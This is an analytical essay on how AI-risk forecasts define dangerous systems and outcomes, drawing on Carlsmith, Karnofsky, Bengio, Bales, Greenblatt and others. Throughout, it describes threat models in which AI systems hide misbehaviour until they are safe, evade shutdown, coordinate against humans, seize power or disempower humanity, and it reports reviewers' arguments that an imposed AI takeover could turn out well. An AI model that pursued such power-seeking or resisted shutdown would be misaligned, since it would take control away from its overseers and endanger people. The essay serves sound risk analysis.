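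Karnofsky thinks we could not rely on unplugging the servers, because the copies would behave themselves until they had somewhere safe to run, perhaps on property that human allies had bought for them. He also argues that AI systems belonging to different countries and companies would not keep each other in check if they were willing to coordinate against us, since what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

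Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on the AI systems being "willing to coordinate." He deliberately sets aside whether they would want to attack and asks what would happen if they did. But adding up their strength makes sense only if they would fight on the same side.

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith lists what a forecaster would still have to explain. All the systems that matter have to be misaligned, which is more likely for copies of one model than for models that different companies trained by different methods. The systems need some way to communicate or to anticipate each other. They also need a reason to cooperate, either a shared goal or a bargain that leaves each with a smaller share of the gains. Even copies of one model might not share a goal. If each wanted power only for itself, the copies would have no particular loyalty to one another, like clones of a selfish psychopath. Misaligned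 systems might also do better by bargaining with humans than with other machines.

AI systems could push people out of power without coordinating, if enough of them pursued their own goals at about the same time. But the timing would need an explanation, because if the failures happen years apart, people have a chance to deal with the first one before the next.

### Motive and opportunity

The 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, also replaces the three APS conditions with a longer list. An AI has to meet all of these conditions before Carlsmith would expect it to "go rogue" in the usual way, by seeking power that its designers did not intend it to have:

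1. It can plan, a plan is driving its behaviour in the case at hand, and it is consistent enough to follow the plan through.
2. The plans it considers include going rogue, which requires it to understand how it could gain power and why power would help.
3. It cares, at least a little, about results far enough ahead to have time to gain power and use it.
4. Going rogue seems better to it, all things considered, than the best alternative.

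The first two concern agency, and the third concerns motivation. Carlsmith focuses most on the last, which he calls the incentive condition. He thinks people have too often argued only that power would be useful to an AI, and he says that his own 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of this. An employee who would like ten million dollars has some incentive to hack into her company's payment system, but she won't necessarily do it.

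Whether she does depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how likely she is to get away with it, and how bad it would be to fail. Carlsmith gives no formula and doesn't assume that agents calculate expected values, but a simple one shows how these considerations fit together. She should steal if

pA − I − (1 − p)F > S,

where p is her chance of success, A is the value to her of the money and the life on the run that comes with it, I is how much she minds what she would have to do, F is how bad failure would be, and S is the value of carrying on as usual.

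Suppose p is 0.5, A is 40, I is 5, F is 20 and S is 10. The left-hand side is 20 − 5 − 10 = 5, which is less than S, so she stays honest even though she values the money four times as much as her ordinary life. Now suppose she is almost certain to succeed and has found a way to steal that doesn't trouble her conscience, so that p is 0.99 and I is 0. She should steal even if she values the money only slightly more than her ordinary life, with A at 11, because 0.99 × 11 − 0.01 × 20 = 10.69, which is more than S.

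Carlsmith explains the older arguments about superintelligence in the same way. These usually involve a machine with a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination. If such a machine could take over very easily and in many different ways, it would be unlikely to fail and could probably find a route that didn't violate its scruples. The argument then needs only a weak form of instrumental convergence, because the machine just has to see some benefit in ruling the world. When takeover is difficult, the argument needs much more information about what the machine wants. Carlsmith also suspects that good control over an AI's scruples might block most routes to takeover, using rules as simple as not lying and not hacking anything.

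Unlike the APS definition, the new list sets no minimum level of ability. Ability matters because it affects the chance of success, so a system too weak to succeed has little reason to try. The conditions now include motives, which Carlsmith dealt with in later steps of the 2021 argument. Because the last condition depends on circumstances, an AI that meets it could stop meeting it after its owner improves security or gives it a better alternative. This makes the list useful to engineers looking for ways to prevent trouble, but awkward for forecasters trying to predict the year in which the first dangerous system will exist.

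Carlsmith partly avoids this problem by describing dangerous situations as well as dangerous systems. In what he calls a global vulnerability condition, whether humanity keeps power depends on some combination of AI systems choosing not to seize it and our active efforts to stop them. A single AI system with a decisive strategic advantage would create this condition, but so might several weaker ones. He thinks we could well avoid the first situation but is less hopeful about the second, because the most promising way to restrain one very powerful AI may be to rely on others, which could also turn against us.

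### Capable systems without agency

If the danger comes from AI systems that pursue goals, it might be possible to avoid it by building intelligent systems that don't. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and the pursuit of goals. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence and have as little as possible of the other two. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. People could use it for research, or to estimate how likely another AI's proposed action was to cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high.

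On this view, agency matters more than ability. A non-agentic system could surpass every human scientist and still be outside the dangerous class, while a less capable agent might already be in it. Carlsmith agrees that people could probably get a lot of useful mental work from non-agentic systems. Looking for weaknesses in code, for example, doesn't seem to require caring about what happens next year.

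Preventing a system from acting directly is not enough, however, because a system that only answers questions can still be a planner if it chooses its answers for their effects. Two weather forecasters might both predict rain, one because rain is likely and the other to keep people away from a rival's picnic, and only the second is planning. A developer would therefore need a way to tell why the system gave its answer, even if nobody meant it to plan. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales make this kind of unintended behaviour central to *Deceit and Power*, where they argue that machine learning could produce systems that deceive people and seek power, although nobody programmed them to do either.

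How people would use the answers also matters. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* considers an AI that makes most decisions in place of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. If executives and ministers always did what a machine recommended, it would have a lot of influence even if it couldn't act on its own. If the machine were an honest Scientist AI, this influence would not be misaligned power-seeking, but it would make a mistake in the system much more harmful.

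### Power that people hand over

Most of the definitions so far start from the AI system's own properties. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that what is at stake is power, not intelligence, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. In their view, a system's abilities matter less than what people connect it to and allow it to do. They add in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* that a company's declaration that it had built AGI, by whatever definition, would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their view as saying that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over a long period, not on sudden breakthroughs.

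They expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They found about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Cotra, Narayanan adds that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks inside real organisations, which takes time however clever the AI is.

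The AI Futures Project replies that the most eager users will determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may be slow to buy a program that predicts blood poisoning, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without asking their institution. The project is mainly interested in AI companies, governments and armed forces. The companies can use their own models for research without anyone's permission. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth 800 million dollars with four of them.

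A doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT gives it some influence but not control of the hospital, and the same is true of a ministry that buys a chatbot. These figures are good evidence that AI spreads quickly as an adviser, but much weaker evidence that people will soon give it power they couldn't take back.

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) applies this objection to military force. Steckler thinks that to take over, AI would have to gain control of existing weapons, build its own, or persuade armies not to fight. As a company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents that controlled the whole internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it. American forces have more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and most of their equipment is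 locked up, operated by people and not connected to the internet. Even the drones that now use AI need someone to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

All this could change, but Steckler doubts it will happen quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. He accepts that AI might overcome any single obstacle, but argues that it would have to overcome many while the world was becoming more alert to the danger.

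Kaveh (2026) makes a similar point about extinction in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the planet to build a civilisation of machines takes a long time at any level of intelligence. This makes the physical world unlike chess, where a better player will beat you even if you can't predict how.

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes how armies might become less cautious about relying on AI. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, countries may need AI to defend themselves against forces that use it, until every military depends on it completely. The systems on opposing sides might then cooperate against both governments. Cotra also considers a company that keeps its best AI to itself and uses it to develop new weapons quickly, which would make a military's helicopters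 less relevant.

Her first scenario needs years of rearmament, so Steckler's evidence about military bureaucracy counts heavily against an early date but tells us less about 2050. Her second scenario avoids the bureaucracy, but somebody still has to build the weapons, so Kaveh's point about materials applies most strongly here. It also matters whether the obstacles are independent. If AI has a 50 per cent chance of getting past each of three independent obstacles, it has a 12.5 per cent chance of getting past them all. But an army that has handed its drones to AI has probably handed over its supply lines and communications too. If AI always got past either all three obstacles or none, the chance of getting past them all would be 50 per cent.

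Capability still matters despite this objection. A system has to be good at something before a general would trust it with a fleet of drones, and persuading people to hand over power is itself a skill. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), a statement from both camps, treats AI as mostly a normal tool until the possible arrival of "strong AGI". So even people who think AGI is no milestone can agree that at some level of ability AI might stop being a normal tool. But the objection does show that forecasters can't get from a test score to a probability of takeover without estimating what people will have put under the system's control.

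### Three hypothetical systems

It is easier to see what these definitions do by applying them to particular cases. Imagine that the following systems exist.

The research model is better at science than any human. It answers questions as accurately as it can and takes no actions, and it doesn't choose its answers for their effects.

The mediocre agent can do most office work about as well as an ordinary employee but is no better than the best humans at anything. It makes long-term plans and understands how power would help it. A company runs a million copies of it.

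The hacker can break into almost any computer. It plans skilfully and knows what it could do with more computing power, but it has no interest in politics and cares only about finishing its current job, which usually takes a few days.

| Definition | Research model | A million mediocre agents | Hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS system | No, because it doesn't plan | Not individually, but perhaps together | Yes |
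| Superintelligence | No | No | No |
| AGI, meaning ordinary human ability at most mental tasks | No | Yes | No |
| Does every task better and more cheaply than workers | No | No | No |
| Transformative AI | Yes, if its discoveries change the world enough | Probably not | Only if its attacks do |
| Able to disempower humanity (Dung) | Not by itself | Probably not | Depends what the computers control |
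| Enough combined force to defeat humanity (Karnofsky) | No | Not yet | No |
| Carlsmith's 2025 conditions | No | Depends on their chance of success | Depends how fast it could gain power |
| Agency alone | No | Yes | Yes |

Definitions based on superintelligence or the every-task threshold leave out all three systems. That is harmless if only a machine that surpasses us at everything could take over. But a forecaster who is less sure of that and uses either definition would miss the hacker, which might be able to shut down hospitals and power stations across a continent. A definition based on agency alone would include too much, such as a single copy of the mediocre agent running on somebody's laptop, which poses little threat. Bengio and colleagues, however, are mainly worried about agents that are also extremely capable.

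Transformative AI is the only definition that clearly includes the research model, because it depends on how much a system changes the world, whether or not the system seeks power. If the model found cures for most diseases and a cheap source of energy, it might transform the world more than any invention in history while remaining docile. The other definitions exclude the model, which makes sense for a forecast of misaligned power-seeking. But an estimate of every risk from AI should include the model, because a terrorist could ask it how to make a virus.

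The million agents are hard to classify because it isn't clear how many systems they are. Under the APS definition, a million copies working together might count as a single system that outperforms any human at running a large business. In 2025, Carlsmith preferred to count each copy as a separate AI, but admitted that this would probably have odd results too. Karnofsky's approach avoids the problem by considering the copies' combined strength, however many systems they count as. But a million is less than half the size of the US military and a tiny fraction of the several hundred million in his example. Under his approach, the same program could therefore enter the dangerous class because its owner rented more computers to run more copies.

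APS includes the hacker, which may make the definition too broad, because an agent whose goals extend only a few days ahead has little reason to seek world domination. Carlsmith's 2025 conditions account for this, but applying them requires estimating how much power the hacker could gain in that time, and the estimate changes as more banks and power stations go online. Dung's definition has the same difficulty. A developer can test whether a program is the best hacker in the world before releasing it, but to find out whether it could disempower humanity, she would also have to know what everyone else had connected to the internet.

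## Takeover, disempowerment and extinction as different events

Two forecasters can agree about which AI systems are dangerous and still be forecasting different disasters. Carlsmith's argument involves three: a very expensive failure, the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity, and an existential catastrophe. Policymakers more often talk about loss of control, a term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Other writers talk about takeover, which Ryan Greenblatt defines in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power.

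The table lists these events in rough order of severity. Each invented case shows how one event could happen without the next.

| Event | Definition | A case that goes no further |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact failure | Misaligned power-seeking causes more than a trillion dollars of damage in total | AI agents steal the money, and engineers then switch them off |
| Loss of control | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | An AI copies itself to computers nobody can find and works on chess problems |
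| Takeover | Misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power | AI systems rule for ten years until people overthrow them |
| Disempowerment | Roughly all of humanity permanently loses power to AI systems | An AI government rules for ever, and rules well |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity's long-term potential is destroyed | People live on in a small reserve and never achieve anything more |
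| Extinction | No humans are left | |

A later event can also happen without the earlier ones. A virus designed with an AI's help could cause extinction without any takeover. Carlsmith notes that an AI might gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. People could then lose power without a trillion dollars of damage.

### Expensive failures and loss of control

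Carlsmith's threshold of a trillion 2021 dollars in damage counts only damage from misaligned power-seeking. A trading program that crashed the markets because of a bad forecast wouldn't count, however much it cost. But the threshold applies to combined damage, so a thousand power-seeking thefts of slightly more than a billion dollars each would meet it, even if no single theft threatened anyone but its victims.

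For comparison, Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about 160 billion dollars and of the Chernobyl nuclear accident at about 770 billion. He also cites an estimate of 16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States alone, which is sixteen times his threshold, yet Americans kept control of their country. A trillion dollars of damage would show that something had gone badly wrong with AI, but it would be much less severe than disempowerment.

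People would also react. Companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or agree to ban certain systems. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents contributed to large reductions in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. He thinks corrections like these could well be enough to avert catastrophe, but describes how they could fail. AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from each failure, or safer systems might cost more and leave cautious users at a disadvantage. Systems with long-term goals might also behave well until they were unlikely to be caught, so visible failures could become rarer while the danger grew.

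Definitions of loss of control vary. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A program that ignored one shutdown command in a hundred would arguably meet this description, even if unplugging it always worked. It would not meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because regaining control would be easy.

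*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses "loss of control" in two senses. A footnote describes two security incidents from the summer of 2026, one reported by the UK AI Security Institute and one by OpenAI, as high-profile cases of loss of control. The main text calls loss-of-control scenarios "prospective", meaning that they haven't happened yet. The probability of a loss of control by the end of 2026 is therefore 100 per cent in the footnote's sense, but still has to be forecast in the main text's stricter sense.

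The looser sense of loss of control is useful for incident reporting. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report. If the law covered only cases where regaining control was impossible, the first report would arrive too late to help. But a forecaster who used the looser definition would count many events that engineers fixed within a day.

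Even definitions with similar wording can cover different causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* focuses on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control, and distinguishes it from "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control in much the same way, but includes gradual changes in society and deliberate decisions to release highly agentic systems as causes.

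An escaped AI that nobody can recall might still have modest aims or little ability to pursue them. To take over, it would probably need computing power, money, and either automated factories or people willing to work for it. Carlsmith stresses that its success would depend on its opponents as well as its own abilities, and that those opponents would have AI too. He therefore treats gaining power as a separate, difficult step after seeking it.

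### What people would lose

Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes power that AI systems acquire by paying people or trading with them, as long as the systems mostly honor the deals. If AI-run companies gradually bought the world's farmland, factories and newspapers at fair prices, this would not be a takeover in his sense, although people might end up with as little influence as they would after one. Unlike Carlsmith's definition of disempowerment, Greenblatt's definition of takeover doesn't require permanence.

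Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that writers have mostly tried to show that AI systems would gain power, which doesn't by itself show that people would lose any. Carlsmith's definition of power concerns what an agent can do, or "power to", which one agent can often gain without taking any from another. "Power over" is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. Arguing directly from AI systems gaining "power to" to people being subject to "power over" uses the word "power" in two senses.

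Bales distinguishes three things that "disempowerment" could mean:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has power over the players too, but the players agree to it and benefit from it.
- **Incapacitation:** People can no longer build good everyday lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter.
- **Disenfranchisement:** Humans no longer have any influence over the direction of civilisation.

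Incapacitation, domination and disenfranchisement can happen separately. Bales imagines a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way. People might live well and take no orders from any machine, so there would be no incapacitation and perhaps no domination. But they would have no say in almost everything civilisation did. Bales considers this largely disenfranchisement but leaves somewhat open whether the word "disempowerment" fits. Carlsmith's phrase "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" doesn't settle it either, so two forecasters could expect this same future and give opposite answers about whether humanity will be disempowered.

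The three outcomes also depend on different facts about AI. An AI has most reason to dominate people if it is strong enough to overpower them but still has something to gain from their work or to fear from their resistance. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and is unsure whether it exists. A system far above it would no longer need human workers. Even inside the zone, trading with people might be safer for the AI than fighting them, because people could fight back with their own AI systems.

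An AI could incapacitate people without wanting anything from them, by using up the land, energy or materials they need to live. However, a system with modest goals would need few resources, so this route mostly requires goals that cover vast areas and long periods and that no amount of resources would satisfy. Disenfranchisement usually requires such goals too. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would follow fairly easily if AI had these goals and far greater abilities than humans, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. A forecast should therefore depend heavily on which kind of disempowerment it covers.

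### When the loss of power is an existential catastrophe

Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, requires a way to measure potential, but Ord deliberately doesn't specify one. Carlsmith discusses two approaches that Ord mentions. One measures potential by the best future still open to us. The other accounts for how hard each future would be to achieve, for example by using the expected value of the future if we followed the best possible policy.

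The problem with the first approach is that "open" can include options no one will take. Carlsmith says it is open to him to jump out of a window, although he won't. In the same sense, a wonderful future is open to a totalitarian government or an AI that has seized power, because either could choose it. If this sense of "open" is enough, hardly anything short of extinction counts as an existential catastrophe.

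One could take probability into account more directly and call any drastic fall in the expected value of the future an existential catastrophe. Suppose a wonderful future is worth 100 and a poor one is worth 1. While people are in charge, each is equally likely. An AI then takes over, and there is only a 1 per cent chance that it will choose the wonderful future. The expected value was

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5,

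and it is now

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99.

The best future still open is worth 100 both before and after, so nothing is lost under the first approach, but 96 per cent of the value is lost under the second.

Defining an existential catastrophe as a large loss of expected value seems a better way to describe a takeover, but it has an odd result. Suppose there was no takeover, and astronomers found that the universe contained only a twentieth of the resources they had thought, making every future worth a twentieth as much. The expected value would fall from 50.5 to about 2.5, so the definition would imply that the astronomers had caused an existential catastrophe, or at least discovered one. Expected values also depend on whose probabilities we use. Carlsmith would want to fix a standard, such as what a forecaster would believe after thinking about the question for six months. Without a standard,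 the forecaster would partly be guessing at her own present beliefs.

He sets these problems aside and uses a looser definition, in which an existential catastrophe drastically reduces the value of the paths that civilisation could "realistically" take, though he lets readers substitute their own. This definition works sensibly for the AI takeover, but people will disagree about which paths are realistic.

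Ord's definition allows for human extinction without an existential catastrophe. He says "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. If people died out peacefully and left behind AI systems that lived rich and worthwhile lives, those systems might fulfil humanity's potential under this definition. A forecaster who assumes extinction is always an existential catastrophe is, perhaps unintentionally, rejecting this possibility.

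Two reviewers of Carlsmith's draft suggested that the future could also go well if AI systems took power against our will. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed it for Open Philanthropy in 2021, thought a catastrophe unlikely even if people failed to correct misaligned systems. He expected the systems' values to be only subtly wrong, and thought they might be better than human values. Tarsney found it plausible that in some cases of disempowerment, people should have given the systems power but didn't.

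Carlsmith considers several reasons for this kind of optimism. He doubts one of them, which is that very intelligent minds might all come to share the same good objectives because those objectives are right. If you program an AI to lose at chess and make it more intelligent, it will get better at losing, and won't come to see that it ought to win. He takes more seriously the possibility that the AI systems would be conscious and happy, or would share some of our values, but doesn't examine it in detail.

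Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for disempowerment without a violent seizure, such as a world where thousands of nearly aligned systems each keep a little power they weren't meant to have. It is weaker for a system that overpowers everyone on Earth, because an AI willing to do this is probably wrong about something important. This is not certain, since some people have seized power by force and then governed better than their predecessors.

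Carlsmith replies to both reviewers that he is forecasting unintentional disempowerment. He doesn't think humans have a deep right to rule over AI. He thinks some AI systems may deserve moral concern and even political rights, and that sharing power with them may turn out to be right. But he wants people to choose this deliberately and with understanding, rather than have it forced on them by systems they have lost control of.

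This is a good reason to try to prevent an imposed transfer of power, even one that might turn out well, but it doesn't show that the result would be an existential catastrophe. Ord's definition depends on how good the future can still be, and a future that began with a wrong could still be excellent. Whether the transfer was imposed matters to the forecast mainly as evidence about the AI's values, because an AI that people chose after careful thought is more likely to have good values than one that took over without their consent.

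### How many people would die

*The Problem*, by Bensinger and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Greenblatt thinks this is too confident, even assuming an AI takeover. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people then living, on average, and would have about a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone within 300 years.

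He considers three ways in which people might die:

1. The AI systems kill people to take power or keep it. Failed attempts along the way might kill many people too.
2. After taking over, the systems expand their industry so quickly that Earth becomes uninhabitable, perhaps by boiling the oceans.
3. The systems want to kill people, or to do something to them that is as bad as death.

Industrial expansion contributes most to Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction, at about 15 percentage points. He thinks unchecked expansion would kill everyone. But keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use. An AI with even a slight motive to keep people alive might therefore do so. Training might have left it with some concern for them, or it might expect a reward from others who cared about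 them, such as aliens it met later. Greenblatt puts the chance that such a motive would exist and be enough to save people at about 70 per cent.

He also explains how a weak motive might fail. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed a serious loss. Several AI systems might be racing each other, so that any system that slowed down would lose. Or the AI might never act on the motive, just as people often neglect things they care about a little, even when those things would take little effort. A weak motive would also do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself, when sparing people could reduce the AI's chance of winning.

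His final sum adds the cases in which everyone dies to the cases in which some survive. In the second group he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the average share killed is

25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%.

One reader replied that there was at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AI would care about people even a little, partly because it is hard to get an AI to care about humans in a way we would recognise, and if developers managed it, there would probably be no takeover. This is a strong objection to the first source of concern. If AI has taken over, efforts to give it good values have at least partly failed, so we can't assume it would care about people as much as we would expect an ordinary AI to. The objection doesn't apply to trade with aliens, but such trade is a rather uncertain basis for a forecast.

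In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects that people would fight back instead of waiting for industry to kill them by accident. He therefore expects a takeover to kill either relatively few people or everyone. His probabilities imply that it would kill about 89 per cent of people on average. The disagreement is also about how likely each death toll is. This matters because forecasts with the same average can give different chances of extinction. A takeover certain to kill half of humanity and one equally likely to kill everyone or no one would both kill 50 per cent of people on average, but the chance of extinction would be zero in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

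Estimates of extinction risk also depend on what counts as extinction. Greenblatt doesn't count people as dead if they agree to have their minds copied into computers, but does count them as dead if an AI rewires their brains into those of completely different people. Someone who counts only living human bodies could reach a different figure for the same future. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes events that kill "all or almost all" humans, so a disaster with ten thousand survivors would qualify, though it wouldn't be extinction in Greenblatt's sense.

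Probability estimates for disempowerment and extinction can also differ widely. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) compares advanced AI with earlier developments such as human intelligence and corporations. Its average estimates were about 16 to 26 per cent for AI gaining control of the resources humans now control, but only about 0.03 to 4 per cent for AI causing human extinction by 2070.

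### Three hard cases

The definitions are easiest to confuse when nobody dies. In one possible future, people vote to give an AI permanent control of the world. In another, people share power with AI systems they can't remove. In a third, an AI seizes power against its developers' intentions but governs better than any human government has. The table gives the classifications that seem to follow from the definitions.

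| Case | Loss of control | Takeover | Disempowerment in Carlsmith's sense | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary handover | Yes, if people can't reverse it | No | No, because people chose it | Depends what the AI does |
| Shared power | Yes | No | Not yet | Depends how much people keep |
| Benevolent AI government | Yes | Yes | Yes, if permanent | Probably not |

Whether a handover of power to an AI counts as voluntary depends on who chose it and how much they knew. If one country of 60 million people votes by a narrow majority to put an AI in charge of its economy and army, and the AI soon controls every other country too, most of humanity will have had no vote. Even if everyone votes, the AI itself may have been by far the most persuasive speaker in the campaign. Carlsmith wants people to choose "with full knowledge", but voters rarely have that. A forecaster has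 to decide how well informed people must be before a transfer of power counts as their own decision.

Carlsmith briefly discusses cases in which people and AI systems share power. An AI might have made so many backup copies that people could get rid of it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. It might control weapons that would make a war with it terribly destructive. People might then reach a compromise and keep some power. He thinks that the situation would already be dire and might not last, because systems that had gained power in this way would probably still have reasons and opportunities to gain more. Such a case would complicate a forecast with a deadline, because if people and AI systems were sharing power in 2070, nobody could say for sure whether permanent disempowerment had begun.

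In Bales's terms, people under the benevolent government would not be incapacitated, since they could build good lives, but they would be disenfranchised, since the AI would decide the direction of civilisation. Whether the AI dominated them would depend on what makes power legitimate. On one view that Bales discusses, power over people isn't domination if those who hold it use it for people's benefit. On a stricter view, it is domination if rulers could ignore people's interests, even if they never do. Someone who expected this future would presumably answer yes to a survey question about "the permanent disempowerment of humanity" but no to one about existential catastrophe.

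### Routes without power-seeking AI

People could also lose power without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, economies and cultures have served people reasonably well only because they needed people to take part. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, that need disappears.

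"Gradual Disempowerment" gives the example of a state that gets most of its money from taxes on AI companies' profits. It would have little reason to give its citizens a say, since it would no longer depend on their work. Citizens might try to protect their jobs and incomes by voting, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of those profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. This would make it easier to replace more workers and make the companies even richer. Anyone who refused to use AI would tend to lose out to rivals who used it.

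Every AI system in this scenario could be doing exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the result could still be permanent disempowerment and an existential catastrophe, the same outcome as in Carlsmith's argument. So a question about permanent disempowerment that doesn't mention the cause should include this scenario, and a question about misaligned power-seeking should exclude it. The idea has also reached the general public. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) describes it as possibly the hardest scenario to stop.

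*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, treats these risks as about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It suggests that people could respond to problems as they appear. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the people who notice a problem may already have lost the influence they need to fix it. Much therefore depends on how quickly influence disappears compared with how quickly voters and governments react, which neither side has measured. The reply also suggests that handing decisions to aligned AI might be very good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, but this argument applies only if people can take the decisions back or the AI stays aligned.

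People could also use AI to seize power. Leaders of past coups needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey, but a leader with enough loyal AI systems might need hardly anyone. Bales mentions this as another form of disempowerment but sets it aside because he is interested in AI systems that seize power themselves. In such a takeover, nearly everyone would lose power, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human dictator would still be directing civilisation. Under Ord's definition, the takeover could be an existential catastrophe if the regime was terrible and never fell.

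Finally, a system might do enormous harm without planning anything. Suppose a program that watches for nuclear missiles mistakes a flock of birds for an attack, and a president believes it and retaliates. The program has no objectives and gains no power, but the war could kill billions of people. In other cases, a person could do the planning and use a program that is very good at designing viruses or breaking into computers, even if the program does not understand power.

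### Why Carlsmith's figure is a lower bound

Carlsmith says that an estimate based on his premises is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because such a catastrophe could also happen under other conditions. Even without strong incentives, someone might build misaligned APS systems out of scientific curiosity. Someone might also deploy them by accident when they didn't look attractive to use. Systems that don't qualify as APS might seek power too. He would raise his estimate slightly to allow for such cases.

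He makes no such allowance for disasters that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as AI giving power to the wrong people.

Carlsmith's figure is a lower bound only on what he himself should believe, given his other estimates. Someone who thinks he overestimated the probability of one of the premises could reasonably put the total risk below his figure, even after adding every route he left out.

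There are still good reasons to treat power-seeking separately. As Carlsmith argues, a power-seeking AI, unlike a faulty missile detector, works against the people trying to stop it. The remedies differ too. Better control over an AI's objectives would help against misaligned power-seeking, but it might make a coup easier by giving its leader more obedient machines. Gradual disempowerment might call for changes to taxes or voting that would do nothing to stop a rogue AI. A government couldn't use a single probability for all of these disasters to decide which ones to spend money on preventing.

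These events are harder to separate when one can lead to another. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors said he was interested in the subject partly because he thought it increased the risk of takeover. A society that had already put AI in charge of its factories and ministries would have less control left to defend. An anonymous reviewer of Carlsmith's draft similarly complained that it neglected correlations between catastrophes from human misuse and those from misaligned AI.

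These connections affect how a forecaster should combine her estimates. Suppose she gives a 5 per cent chance each to a catastrophe involving misaligned power-seeking, one involving an AI-assisted coup and one involving gradual disempowerment. The total is 15 per cent if no catastrophe could involve more than one of these, but 5 per cent if any catastrophe would involve all three. She also has to decide how to classify mixed cases. If a general used AI to overthrow his government and the AI later overthrew him, Carlsmith's forecast would include the result, provided the AI was an APS system and the general hadn't intended it.

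## How the definitions enter Carlsmith's six-premise estimate

Carlsmith multiplies six conditional probabilities, one for each premise of his argument.

| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build practically PS-aligned APS systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
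| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The whole calculation is

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%.

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities in sequence gives a 13.5 per cent chance that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and a 5.4 per cent chance that it disempowers humanity by then. The 40 per cent he assigns to the fifth premise, disempowerment, applies only if people have already built APS systems, found them hard to align and suffered a trillion dollars of damage.

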